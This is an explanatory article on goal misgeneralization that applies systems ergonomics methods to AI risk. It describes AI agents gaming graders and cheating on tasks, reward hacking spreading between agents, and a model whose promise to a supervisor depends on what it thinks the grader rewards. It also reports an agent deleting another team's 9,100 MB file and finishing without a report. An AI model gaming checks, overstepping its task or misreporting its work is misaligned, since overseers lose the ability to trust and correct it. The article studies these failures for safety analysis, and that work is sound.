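# Modeling goal misgeneralization as a sociotechnical failure with systems ergonomics methods

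## Goal misgeneralization and the methods of systems ergonomics

Goal misgeneralization is a machine learning failure in which a trained AI system keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example in a simulated forest, where a learning agent, a program that improves by trial and error, earned rewards for chopping trees. The trees grew back faster when more of them were standing, so the agent would have earned the most in the long run by leaving part of the forest alone. Instead, it became good at chopping and, in most copies of the simulation, cut down every tree. It then earned almost no reward for a long period before it learned to hold back. In versions where a bare forest could not regrow, the loss was permanent.

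Nobody had told the agent to look after the forest. Accident investigators know a human version of this pattern, in which people across an organization do their own jobs efficiently and a ferry capsizes. Systems ergonomics, a branch of human factors (the study of people at work with technology), deals with such accidents by analysing whole organizations instead of single users or devices. Its practitioners draw diagrams of who decides what, what each function is for and which information goes where. In the 2020s, some of them began to apply these diagrams to hypothetical, highly capable AI systems. It is not obvious that the diagrams can show an AI trading away something people care about, since their inventors designed them for human workers and industrial plants.

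### Wrong goals and where they come from

Developers train a neural network by scoring its behaviour, not by writing a goal into it, and the training procedure adjusts the network until the scores are high. More than one goal may fit the same high scores. The learned goal is the one that best explains what the trained system does, and it can differ from the goal the developers specified.

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization without requiring that a model have "desires" or represent a goal internally. In their definition, a model is capable of a task in some setting if developers could quickly tune it to do the task well there. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if an observer can view that behaviour, without any tuning, as a good performance of the task. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the model in a new setting still has the capabilities that the intended goal requires,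 but behaves consistently with some other goal and not with the intended one. This definition suits safety analysts, who mostly have to judge a system by its behaviour. Its weak point is the word "capable", and Shah and colleagues call their own account of that word provisional.

Goal misgeneralization requires the agent to remain capable, which distinguishes it from incompetence. In another of their simulations, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one spot, which is incompetence. They then restored the view and replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent skilfully avoided obstacles and followed the bot, incurring repeated penalties. It scored well below an agent that stands still or wanders at random, which usually scores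 zero or one.

In less clear cases, a low score doesn't show whether a system is confused or misdirected. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports a way to tell the two apart. The researchers scored agents on both the true goal and a suspected proxy goal, a stand-in that agrees with the true goal in ordinary training levels. They never used the proxy for training. An agent that fails at the true goal but does well on the proxy has kept its skills. For a game of keys and chests, the researchers could not easily define a proxy, so they counted keys instead. A test level has at most three chests within reach, so an agent that carries more than three keys probably overvalues keys.

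A lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows formally why training cannot be relied on to rule out the wrong goal. Let *U* be the goal the developers reward and *V* a rival goal. Suppose that in every training situation exactly the same policies, or rules for choosing actions, are optimal for *U* and for *V*, but that in at least one situation outside training, every policy that is optimal for *V* scores very badly on *U*. An agent that optimizes *V* everywhere and has a correct picture of the world is then indistinguishable in training from an agent that optimizes *U*. A training procedure that may return any capable agent with optimal behaviour in training may therefore return this one, which will pursue *V* competently in the new situation and fail at *U*. The proof shows that such an agent is a possible result of training, but not that it is a likely one.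 Which agent training produces depends, as Shah and colleagues note, on the model's built-in biases and on chance, such as the random numbers that training starts from.

All of this assumes that the developers rewarded the right thing. Often they do not, and the objective itself is wrong or leaves out something people care about. This is specification failure, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "goal misspecification." The report cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but did not make the answers correct more often. Its example of goal misgeneralization is an agent that learned to collect a coin from one fixed place and kept going there after researchers had moved the coin.

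A rough way to distinguish a wrong objective from goal misgeneralization is to use the training objective to score what the system did in the new setting. If the score is high but people still strongly object to what it did, the objective was wrong. If the score is low but the system is clearly pursuing something else competently, it learned a different goal from the one it was given. A system can have both problems.

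An unstated value is something people care about that is missing from the goal a system pursues. A system can sacrifice such a value because its objective left it out or because the system learned a goal that omits it. *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (McLean, Read and colleagues, 2021) mentions a hypothetical AI tasked with eradicating cancer, which works out that it can do so more efficiently by killing the people genetically predisposed to the disease. Its instruction left out the value of those people's lives. In the simulated forest, the reward, added up over a long enough time, did include the value of standing trees, but the agent learned a goal that left it out. An onlooker would see much the same thing in both cases, a capable system destroying something valuable, but the repairs differ. The designers of the cancer system need to change its objective, whereas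 the forest agent's objective needed no change. The agent learned the wrong goal because, until the trees ran short, all its experience had favoured chopping more of them.

The ergonomics literature tends not to separate the goals an AI is given from the goals it learns in training. The same review by McLean and colleagues sorted the risks in sixteen articles on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level ability or more across most tasks. One category, "AGIs being given or developing unsafe goals", comes close to the distinction in its wording but puts both kinds of goal together. Its definition mentions human attempts to make goals safe and an AI altering itself, but not training. *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems* (McLean, King and colleagues, 2023) repeats that category in a list of suspected risks and adds "inadequate goal alignment" as a separate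 one. *When tomorrow comes* (Salmon, Baber and colleagues), a study of an imagined AI combat aircraft, makes "goal alignment risks" one of its five main categories and describes it as new to conventional safety management. A broad category does little harm in a list of risks, but it is a poorer guide to choosing controls, because a reviewer who checks the objective line by line will catch an omission and miss a goal that went wrong in training.

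### Systems ergonomics and its diagrams

A sociotechnical system consists of people, organizations, rules and machines that together produce an outcome. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies this idea to AI. It defines the system to include the AI artefact, the people around it and the institutions in which its output supports or replaces decisions, so safety is a property of the whole system. Dobbe gives the example of software that predicts crime. Even if engineers make the model fair by some statistical measure, police who use their discretion in neighbourhoods they already over-police will keep making more arrests there, and those arrests become data for the next model. Inspecting the model alone would not reveal this problem.

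Researchers in human factors came to this view after disasters in the 1980s and 1990s, including Chernobyl and the space shuttle Challenger, that they could not explain well as one person's mistake. In *‘Remixing Rasmussen’*, Waterson, Jenkins and colleagues center that history on Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark. Rasmussen's group started with control systems for hazardous plants. Accident records led them to study the operators, then the managers who set the operators' conditions, and finally the law.

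*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes a risk management hierarchy with government at the top, followed by regulators and associations, the company, its management, the staff and, at the bottom, the work with its hazardous process. Decisions pass down as laws, regulations, company policy and plans, and information comes back up as work reports, incident reports and safety reviews. Values also change as they pass down. Lawmakers weigh safety against employment and the trade balance in general terms, and each lower level has to interpret the result for its own circumstances, so the number of possible ways to carry it out grows at every level. Technology changes faster than management, and management changes faster than legislation.

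The abstraction hierarchy describes a single system, from its purpose down to its physical parts, and does not include government or staff. In Rasmussen's 1997 version, the levels are goals, priorities, functions, processes and physical configuration. Moving up from an item shows why it is there, and moving down shows how it works. For example, a roadside camera is there to monitor traffic, and traffic is monitored for safety. Building such a hierarchy is called work domain analysis. Because the analysis can start from purposes alone, it can be used for systems that do not exist yet, and McLean and colleagues used it to invent the AI road manager in their 2023 study. In an extension called broken-nodes analysis, the analyst supposes that each item in the hierarchy fails and asks what risk follows.

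"Rasmussen's hierarchy" can mean either the risk management hierarchy or the abstraction hierarchy, and the two are easy to confuse. One figure in Rasmussen's 1997 paper contains both. It maps an accident across the levels of society and attaches small abstraction hierarchies, running from goals to configuration, to a regional planner and a transport scheduler. Waterson and colleagues suspect the two are related. They compare Rasmussen's diagrams from the 1970s and 1980s and speculate that he gradually shifted his attention from the operator's mental operations up to managers and organizations. But a value is missing from the risk management hierarchy when nobody in authority has made a rule about it, and from the abstraction hierarchy when the analyst has recorded nothing in the system as being there to serve it. Either gap can exist without the other. For example, a country may have laws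 to protect pedestrians while the written purposes of a machine on its roads mention only traffic flow.

AcciMap, which Rasmussen developed with Inge Svedung, places the contributing causes of an accident on the levels of the risk management hierarchy and links them with arrows. There are usually six levels, from government policy and budgeting down to equipment and surroundings. In Rasmussen's own example, a truck ends up in a roadside ditch and spills oil into a drinking-water reservoir. The driver was going too fast on a narrow road, but the map also includes the transport schedule, the rules on dangerous goods, the cost-conscious design of the tank and national transport policy. Analysts have a lot of freedom in drawing these maps, perhaps too much, and two teams might well map the same accident differently. Waterson and colleagues reviewed 26 studies that used the method between 2000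 and 2015 and found that 15 gave no details of how the map was made.

Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST) describes a system as three linked networks rather than as levels: the tasks, the agents who carry them out, and the information that tasks and agents use. Agents can be people, organizations or machines, so an AI can be included in the same way as a police force or a phone app. Broken-links analysis uses these networks to predict risks. For each transfer of information, the analyst supposes that it does not happen and records the resulting risk. McLean and colleagues give the example of an AI road manager that can no longer communicate with its fleet of self-driving vehicles. They consider it a strength that the method finds risks across the whole system, not only where the accident happens.

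STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) is safety engineer Nancy Leveson's theory that accidents result from inadequate control. Control includes regulations and workplace cultures in which people report problems, as well as steering and switches. Every controller, human or automatic, needs a goal that includes safety constraints, a way to act on the process it controls, feedback, and a model of that process. Dobbe explains that control can fail in four ways: the controller takes an unsafe action, omits a necessary one, acts at the wrong time, or continues an action for too long or too short a time. Analysts can use STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), the hazard analysis method based on STAMP, to look for these errors before anyone gets hurt.

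### Three questions for every method

These methods were made for other purposes, so each will probably need adjustment to fit a misgeneralizing AI. How well each one fits depends on the answers to three questions.

1. Does the diagram have a place for a value that is missing from the system's goal?
2. Does it separate the goal people gave the system from the goal the system learned?
3. Can it show harm when every part and every link works and the AI chooses its own means?

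Missing values are hard to include in a diagram because analysts draw only what they have thought of. The problem is older than AI. Rasmussen observed that the criteria people work by are very often "implicit in company or local work practice" and hard to make explicit. A row or box for values gives an analyst a reason to look for unstated ones, but doesn't ensure that the analyst finds them. Dobbe's example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities, using a risk classification system, wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many ran up steep debts and lost their homes. The families' welfare was an unstated value that would have had an obvious place in a diagram of the process. Dobbe argues that a proper model would have included the effect of a false accusation on a family's finances and health, and that designers could then have written constraints to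 prevent that harm.

Separating the given goal from the learned one is a less familiar demand. Managers and designers know that an instruction may fail to arrive or arrive garbled, and a network of information flows can show both. But training can go wrong even when the objective is delivered in full. A method that allows for false beliefs does not necessarily capture this failure either. In Leveson's account, accidents often happen because the controller's model of the process does not match the process, whereas the agent in the lemma about *U* and *V* has a correct model of the world and fails because it pursues a different goal from the one it was given. A diagram with a single box for the controller's goal cannot show this difference unless the analyst adds a second box.

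The remaining question concerns harm without breakdown, which matters because of agentic optimization, in which an AI system chooses its own means to a goal and searches for actions that score better on it. Systems ergonomics should, in principle, be well prepared for this. Rasmussen held that people can do their work in many ways and look for those that take less effort, while their managers press for lower cost. Together, these pressures push work towards the edge of what is safe. In the *Herald of Free Enterprise* disaster at Zeebrugge in 1987, decision makers in vessel design, harbour design, cargo, passengers and scheduling had each optimized locally, and their combined decisions created the conditions for the ferry to capsize. Such an accident can happen without a coincidence of independent failures. Much of this account still holds if an optimizing AI replaces one of those decision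 makers. The comparison is limited, however, because a scheduler who shortens a docking procedure generally knows that passengers' lives matter, whereas a learned goal may not include them at all.

The methods are less suited to goal misgeneralization than the theory is. Waterson and colleagues describe AcciMaps as typically focusing on failures at the six levels. Broken-links and broken-nodes analyses start by breaking a link or a node, and McLean and colleagues say their study of the AI road manager concentrated on information that does not get through. STAMP instead starts from the first of Leveson's lessons in Dobbe's list, that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Dobbe discusses a fatal 2016 crash in Florida in which a Tesla running on its Autopilot driver-assistance system did not brake for a truck crossing the highway. US investigators found that the designers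 had not built the system to identify such a truck, and that the design let the driver disengage from driving for long stretches. A list of broken parts would have missed both problems, because they were limits of the design.

A method can therefore pass one question and fail another, since each question concerns a different part of the method. A missing value or a second goal can appear in the diagram only if the diagram has a box for it. The third question depends mainly on how the analyst uses the finished diagram. An abstraction hierarchy has a level for priorities, where an unstated value could go, but an analyst who considers only what happens when items fail will miss the case in which they all work. A control diagram can show a harmful action by a controller that is working properly and still list the designers' stated goal as the controller's goal.

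Some ergonomists use several methods together. *Summoning the demon?* (2023), a conference paper, describes such a "many model" approach, in which three methods are applied to one imagined AI combat aircraft. Combining methods is most useful when they rest on different assumptions. Broken-links and broken-nodes analysis use quite different diagrams, but they share the assumption that problems begin when something stops working.

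## Laboratory cases of goals that generalized wrongly

The first published demonstrations of goal misgeneralization used small video games, where researchers control exactly what an agent sees in training and what changes afterwards. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) adapted CoinRun, a game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns points. Software generates a new layout for every level, so the agent, a neural network that sees only the pixels on the screen, cannot rely on a memorized route.

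In the training levels the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent became good at reaching it. The researchers then moved the coin to random places within the agent's reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. The reward had been correct throughout, but moving right and getting the coin had earned the same points in every training level, and moving right seems to have been easier to learn.

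An agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident. To allow for this, the researchers calculated how often an agent would run into a coin it could not see, and they counted deaths and stuck agents separately, as failures of capability. The paper plots the resulting rates but doesn't give the numbers. Even agents that had only ever found the coin at the end of the level missed it less often than the calculation predicted for an invisible coin, so they may not have ignored it completely. A follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), makes that doubtful. It trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels, and the agent did only 3.63% better than a baseline that ignores the coin. Skill at avoiding monsters and lava could plausibly explain that difference.

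When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for the moved coin far more reliably, and a larger share helped further. An agent that ignored the coin would have lost at most about 2% of its training reward, yet that was enough to steer most of the learning towards the right goal. The thousands of different layouts in the original training had not done this, because none of them separated the two goals.

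It is harder to say exactly what goal the agent had learned. The training method uses two parts, a critic that estimates how much reward lies ahead and an actor that chooses the moves. On 950 images from the game, the critic gave much higher estimates near the end of a level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference, even though the reward was for the coin. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the actor went straight through it all 114 times it got that far. An actor that shared the critic's estimates would have stopped at the wall. If the learned goal is the one that best explains what the system does, the agent had learned to move right. But an engineer who inspected only the critic would have concluded that the goal was to reach the wall.

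In another of these games, the agent had to open chests with keys and earned points only for the chests. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. When the researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to pick up the keys displayed in its own inventory. It had learned to treat collecting keys as a goal in itself rather than a means of opening chests. This mistake is relevant to abstraction hierarchies, which are drawn to record what each thing is for.

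### The formal definition and two contrasting cases

Shah and colleagues' 2022 definition covers any learning system and uses two sets of goals. A "train goal" is any goal that fits the system's behaviour in training, and a "test goal" is any goal that fits its behaviour in the new setting. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the system is still capable in the new setting, but some other goal is a test goal and the intended goal no longer is. In CoinRun, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level are both train goals, but only reaching the end is a test goal.

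Langosco and colleagues had used a narrower, probabilistic definition. It compares two explanations of a path τ that the system takes through the new setting. One is that the system is an agent pursuing some reward, and the other is that it is a "device", following rules that aim at nothing. The system misgeneralizes if it earns little reward and, on average,

*p*(τ | agent) > *p*(τ | device).

The calculation worked well in a small grid, where it gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy heading for the goal's old position was an agent, and 0.0674 for a policy that was simply lost. Nobody can compute these probabilities in large environments. Unlike the definition used by Shah and colleagues, this one does not require the system to remain capable of the intended task.

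Two of their cases differ from CoinRun. In the first, an agent on a grid earned a point for each apple it collected and lost a point whenever a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which earned no points but destroyed any monster that ran into the agent. The researchers trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields made sense. They then ran it for 200 steps. Later in these longer episodes, it had often destroyed all the monsters, but it kept collecting shields and neglected the apples. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps had encountered grids without monsters during training, and it behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200.

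In this case, the agent's own success changed its setting, and the only outside difference was that it ran for longer. A safety analyst who rechecks a system only after a new site, a new user or a software update would have no reason to recheck this one.

The other case involved Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The researchers gave it ten worked examples in which it asked for the values of exactly two unknown variables and then evaluated a sum. Gopher also coped with one unknown and with three. But given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" It behaved as though the goal were to ask at least one question before answering. The prompt also included an instruction to give the answer once all the values were known, which explicitly covered this situation, but the examples had more influence. This matters for organizations, which tend to assume that a system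 follows the written rules it is given.

Shah and colleagues designed many of their cases to go wrong, and they caution that such cases are weak evidence of how often the failure happens in practice. They could not classify one case, in which InstructGPT, a language model tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice in answer to a question about stealing from a grocery store. Perhaps its training contained few harmful questions, so that "give an informative answer" fitted the scores as well as the intended goal did. That would be goal misgeneralization. But the people who rated its answers during training had instructions to put helpfulness first. If they preferred answers like this one, the training rewarded the advice and the specification was at fault. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings were inconsistent. To decide between these explanations, an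 investigator would need the raters' instructions and a record of how they applied them, which further conversation with the model could not replace.

### Language models and agents in 2026

Modern language models train on so many tasks that nobody can list everything that stayed fixed, and researchers have no single feature to change, as they had with the coin in CoinRun. They can instead test for one suspected goal at a time. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a collaboration between OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model pursues whatever is rewarded by its grader, the program or model that scores its work. They compare the problem to CoinRun because a model that seeks approval and a model that pursues the intended goal look the same as long as the grader rewards the behaviour that the designers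 want.

Telling a model in a prompt what its grader likes does not separate the two reliably, because models can be suspicious of such claims. The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs by further training. They wrote synthetic news articles, textbooks and academic papers that treated some invented fact as true, and trained two copies of one model on opposite versions. In the first copy's documents, graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a repeated operation in the Python programming language, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. In the second copy's documents the preferences are reversed. Both copies then write code, and the researchers calculate

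grader gap = (share of comprehensions when the grader favours them) − (share of comprehensions when leadership favours them).

A model that always sided with the grader would have a gap of 100 percentage points. If the documents only made comprehensions more familiar, both copies would use them more often and the subtraction would cancel the increase.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to successive saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training. The gap stayed small when the documents set two other authorities, such as users and developers, against each other. A similar pattern appeared in a test of honesty, in which the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without it. Whether a late version kept its promise depended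 heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded, much more so than for an early version. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports the growth only on some coding and alignment tasks.

The researchers checked their measure on models whose behavior they already knew. Redwood Research, another safety organization, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on its tasks. The cheating version's grader gap for comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. The gap changed much less for a second cheating model, based on Kimi K2.5, which was consistent with Redwood's impression that this model had not learned to cheat as thoroughly.

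This is about as close as recent work comes to repeating the moved-coin test in a large language model, because the experiment separates two goals that coincided in training. It does not describe the models that the public uses, which have had safety training. Seeking the grader's approval is also not always goal misgeneralization. Real graders make mistakes, and a model that learned to exploit those mistakes was pursuing what its training rewarded. The fault lies wholly in the learned goal only if the grading was sound.

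Public test results for AI agents mostly measure something cruder. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%. The margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%.

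One of the incidents resembles the deforested grid of Shah and colleagues. An agent assigned to free space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. If the agent was pursuing only free space, the other team's work was an unstated value.

The rate of cheating does not show which goal an agent learned, however. As Højmark and colleagues point out, a model may cheat out of a narrow habit, such as marking difficult software tests to be skipped, without reasoning about rewards. Conversely, a model that cares only about the grader's approval will behave well as long as it expects the grader to punish cheating. A cheating rate of 0.8% is useful to a customer who wants to delegate work, but the agent could have the intended goal or could be avoiding cheating only because it expects the grader to punish it.

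The rate also depends on what the agent has recently seen. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Rejecting the cheat did little to prevent further cheating once other agents had read it. Part of what looks like a trait of the model therefore comes from how people have deployed it, a kind of effect ergonomists already study.

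### Optimizing a goal that omits something people value

The forest and the deleted file are more troubling than the missed coin, which harmed nobody, because the agent sacrificed something valuable to do better at something else. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when an optimizer will do this.

In their model, people care about *L* attributes of the world, and more of each is always better. A robot receives a proxy goal that counts only *J* of these attributes, where *J* is smaller than *L*. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. Each attribute has a minimum value. The robot increases its proxy step by step until the proxy is as high as it can go.

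If this process converges, every attribute that the proxy omits ends at its floor. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the robot could score better by lowering it slightly and spending the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy counts, so the process would not yet have converged. The robot lowers omitted attributes only to free resources for the ones that are counted.

This theorem does not establish that people end up worse off, since the gains might outweigh the losses. A second theorem gives the condition under which they do. Roughly, it must be impossible to hold welfare at a given level while any attribute rises or falls without limit. When that is true and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes welfare below any given level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content recommendation system. Its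 designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but its proxy counts only the first two. Total welfare rises, levels off and then falls quickly, and the same happens when the proxy counts any other pair.

In an example with two attributes, a delivery service devotes resources *s* to speed and *c* to care, where neither can be negative and their sum cannot exceed 100. People's utility is √*s* + √*c*, but the goal includes only *s*.

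| Stage | *s* | *c* | Utility, √*s* + √*c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 36 | 36 | 6 + 6 = 12 |
| After using the spare resources | 64 | 36 | 8 + 6 = 14 |
| After pressing on to the limit | 100 | 0 | 10 + 0 = 10 |

At the start, 28 units are idle. Putting them into speed takes nothing from care and raises utility from 12 to 14, close to the maximum of about 14.1, which an even split of 50 and 50 would give. Every further unit of speed has to come out of care, and people lose more from the reduced care than they gain from the added speed. Utility falls slowly at first and does not drop below its starting value until *s* reaches about 95, so someone who compares the service with how it used to be will see an improvement over almost the whole increase in speed.

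The loss in this example depends on the starting point. A service that began with *s* at 16 and *c* at 9, for a utility of 7, would also finish at 100 and 0, but its customers would be better off, with a utility of 10, even though care fell to zero. The loss depends equally on the assumption that the optimizer never stops, because an agent that stopped at 64 would only have helped customers. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can also gain, in theory, if they revise the proxy at regular intervals instead of fixing it once.

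Their paper concerns goals that people specify badly, but the arithmetic is the same if *c* was missing only from the goal that the agent learned. In both cases the agent takes the service from 12 to 14 to 10, and only the score on the original reward differs. That score climbs from 36 to 64 to 100 if the developers specified *s* alone, but falls from 14 to 10 at the end if they specified √*s* + √*c*. The fall is visible only if somebody keeps calculating the score after training ends.

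### What a diagram of CoinRun would have to contain

A diagram of CoinRun would need separate entries for the reward and the learned goal. Shah and colleagues distinguish more finely between what the designers want, the objective they actually use, and the objective that the behaviour reveals. In CoinRun the first two agree, so an analyst should be able to mark the reward as correct. The behaviour departs from both after the coin moves.

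Two boxes with different labels would record that departure without explaining it. The explanation is that every training level gave the same points for reaching the coin as for reaching the end. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* calls this "goal-environment ambiguity". The analyst would have to record it as a property of the set of training levels, because it is neither a component that can fail nor a message that can go astray. The analyst would also have to name the rival goal, because a set of levels is ambiguous only between particular goals. For example, levels that cannot separate "coin" from "right" may still separate "coin" from "avoid monsters".

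The diagram also needs to include the changed setting, which a single snapshot cannot show because the agent behaves faultlessly until the coin moves. It must show the system before and after the change, or include an entry for the feature that stayed fixed in training and later varied. For the agent that ran out of monsters, the arrow leading to the changed setting would start at the agent itself, because its own actions caused the change.

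Every part shown in this drawing works. The agent receives the full reward and sees the screen, and its controls respond. But somebody chose the training levels, and changing one level in fifty would have made a large difference. An AcciMap can include that decision, together with the people who made it and the schedule or budget they were working to.

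## An imagined AI combat aircraft analysed by its purposes and values

The CoinRun researchers could move a coin and watch what their agent did, but ergonomists who wanted to study a far more capable AI had no such system to observe. A group led from the University of the Sunshine Coast in Australia therefore imagined an uncrewed combat aircraft controlled by artificial general intelligence. Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2022), in *It’s risk, Jim, but not as we know it*, used broken-nodes analysis to look for the aircraft's risks. A year later, *Summoning the demon?* applied three methods to the same kind of aircraft. The longest of the studies, by Salmon and colleagues (2024), combines broken-nodes analysis with broken-links analysis, which follows flows of information.

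In June 2026 the US Air Force awarded contracts to Anduril Industries and General Atomics for about 1,000 semi-autonomous aircraft that will fly alongside crewed fighters, according to the OECD's *US Air Force Awards Contracts for Semi-Autonomous Combat Aircraft Fleet* (2026). The imagined aircraft is much more capable, with an AI that could improve itself and take on tasks its designers never planned for.

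### Inventing a system in order to analyse it

Ergonomists usually start from a real workplace, where they can watch people work and read accident reports. When the workplace does not exist yet, they face the envisioned world problem. They usually respond by describing the future system in enough detail to apply ordinary methods to the description.

The road manager study, by the same eight authors as the aircraft papers, explains how they do this. McLean and colleagues held three online workshops. In the first, they discussed which current road transport functions an AI could take over. In the other two, they built an abstraction hierarchy, starting with the goals the AI would serve and then asking which people, machines and infrastructure the system would need. They considered legal and ethical requirements such as privacy and fairness, and whether road users would trust the AI. They also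 discussed the possible consequences of their choices, and used their notes in the risk assessment.

This analysis is somewhat circular, because the people who invent the system also draw its hierarchy and judge its risks. A danger that none of them imagines will be missing from both the system and the analysis, and there is no accident record to correct them. The argument for doing it anyway is that the alternative is to wait for accidents. *Pathways to Failure?*, an earlier study of railway level crossings by Salmon, Lenne and colleagues, calls it unacceptable that organizations have to suffer losses before they can work on prevention. That argument is stronger for a technology whose first serious accident might be irreversible.

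### Five levels, from purposes to physical objects

The level crossing study applies an abstraction hierarchy to a familiar system. The top level contains the system's functional purposes and the external constraints on its operation. Below that are "values and priority measures", then the general functions the system has to perform, such as alerting road users to a train. The fourth level lists what the physical objects can do, such as giving a visual warning, and the fifth lists the objects themselves, including flashing lights, bells and boom gates. The scheme does not depend much on its subject, and *With Crisis Comes Opportunity* uses the same five levels to describe the football department of an Australian club.

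Links join the levels, and every node must be an end that the linked nodes below it achieve and a means to the linked nodes above it. The flashing lights, for example, are a means to a visual warning, which is a means to alerting the road user. If an analyst can't link an object to anything above it, they have either forgotten a function or found something the system doesn't need.

The values level is narrower than the ordinary meaning of "values", because Salmon and colleagues define values and priority measures as the criteria that organizations use to measure progress towards the system's purposes. Suppose a combat aircraft has the single purpose of destroying enemy air defences. The number of missile sites destroyed clearly belongs on the values level. Sparing the lives of villagers near a site does not count as progress towards that purpose, so an analyst has to either enter their lives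 at the top level as an external constraint or widen the purpose to include protecting them.

The analyst's skill matters, and the method is not easy to learn. Naikar, a scientist at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation, worked on describing the procedure for people who could not learn it as apprentices to an expert. One aim was to make at least parts of the procedure empirically testable.

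### How a broken node becomes a risk

The level crossing study already contains the main idea of broken-nodes analysis. The researchers first built their hierarchy from driving studies, surveys, interviews with road users and train drivers, and a workshop with specialists. One experienced analyst then looked for functions whose failure could lead to a collision between a train and a road user, most obviously keeping the two apart. Next, the analyst looked for other functions whose failure could cause that one to fail, such as alerting the road user, and followed the links down to the processes and objects involved. The analyst considered how each of these might fail, and rated every resulting path low, medium or high for both probability and seriousness.

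In one path, the operator cannot afford proper maintenance and the flashing lights fail. Nobody monitors the equipment, so the operator doesn't find out, and a driver who gets no warning collides with a train. The analyst rated this path medium for probability and high for seriousness. In another path, a driver fails to notice working lights at a crossing without boom gates. Salmon and colleagues point out that this happened in 2007 at Kerang, Australia, where a collision between a truck and a passenger train killed 11 passengers.

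The match with Kerang is weaker evidence than it looks because some of the same researchers had already published an analysis of that crash. The researchers describe the level crossing study as highly exploratory and recommend comparing the method's predictions with later accidents, which is impossible for an imagined aircraft.

The study also applies only part of its theory. In theory, an analyst can use the hierarchy to find harm that arises either when the system fails to achieve a function or when it achieves its functions. The study's analyst looked only for failures, and every example path in the paper begins with a function "not achieved".

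### A finding about success from a method about failure

Salmon and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the combat aircraft's most critical risks arise when the AI tries to achieve its goals "at the expense of other system values", or when it becomes so intelligent that people can no longer manage it, rather than when it performs poorly. This main finding is surprising given the procedure.

The paper is not open access, and its public abstract reports the result but not the steps that led to it. A likely explanation for the result is that values are nodes too, so an analyst can suppose that a value fails just as they can suppose that a radio stops working. Breaking a node such as "civilian safety" means supposing that the aircraft no longer protects civilians, which can happen even when every sensor and weapon works. Asking how this could happen gives the analyst a reason to consider an aircraft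 that does better on one value by sacrificing another. Analysts can therefore find this kind of harm with a failure-based method, provided that the sacrificed value already has a node.

*Summoning the demon?* reports the same finding in nearly the same words. This adds little confirmation, because the same eight people wrote both papers and invented the aircraft they analysed. The finding is best treated as the considered opinion of experienced safety researchers. It agrees with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about goals that leave things out.

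The 2024 study sorts its risks into five categories: sub-optimal performance, goal alignment, super-intelligence, over-control and enfeeblement. The abstract does not define them or give the number of risks in each. Goal alignment and super-intelligence seem to correspond to the two dangers in the 2022 finding. In writing on AI risk, "enfeeblement" usually means that people lose skills or independence because they leave too much to machines. "Over-control" is harder to interpret, but may refer to people restricting the AI so tightly that it cannot do its job.

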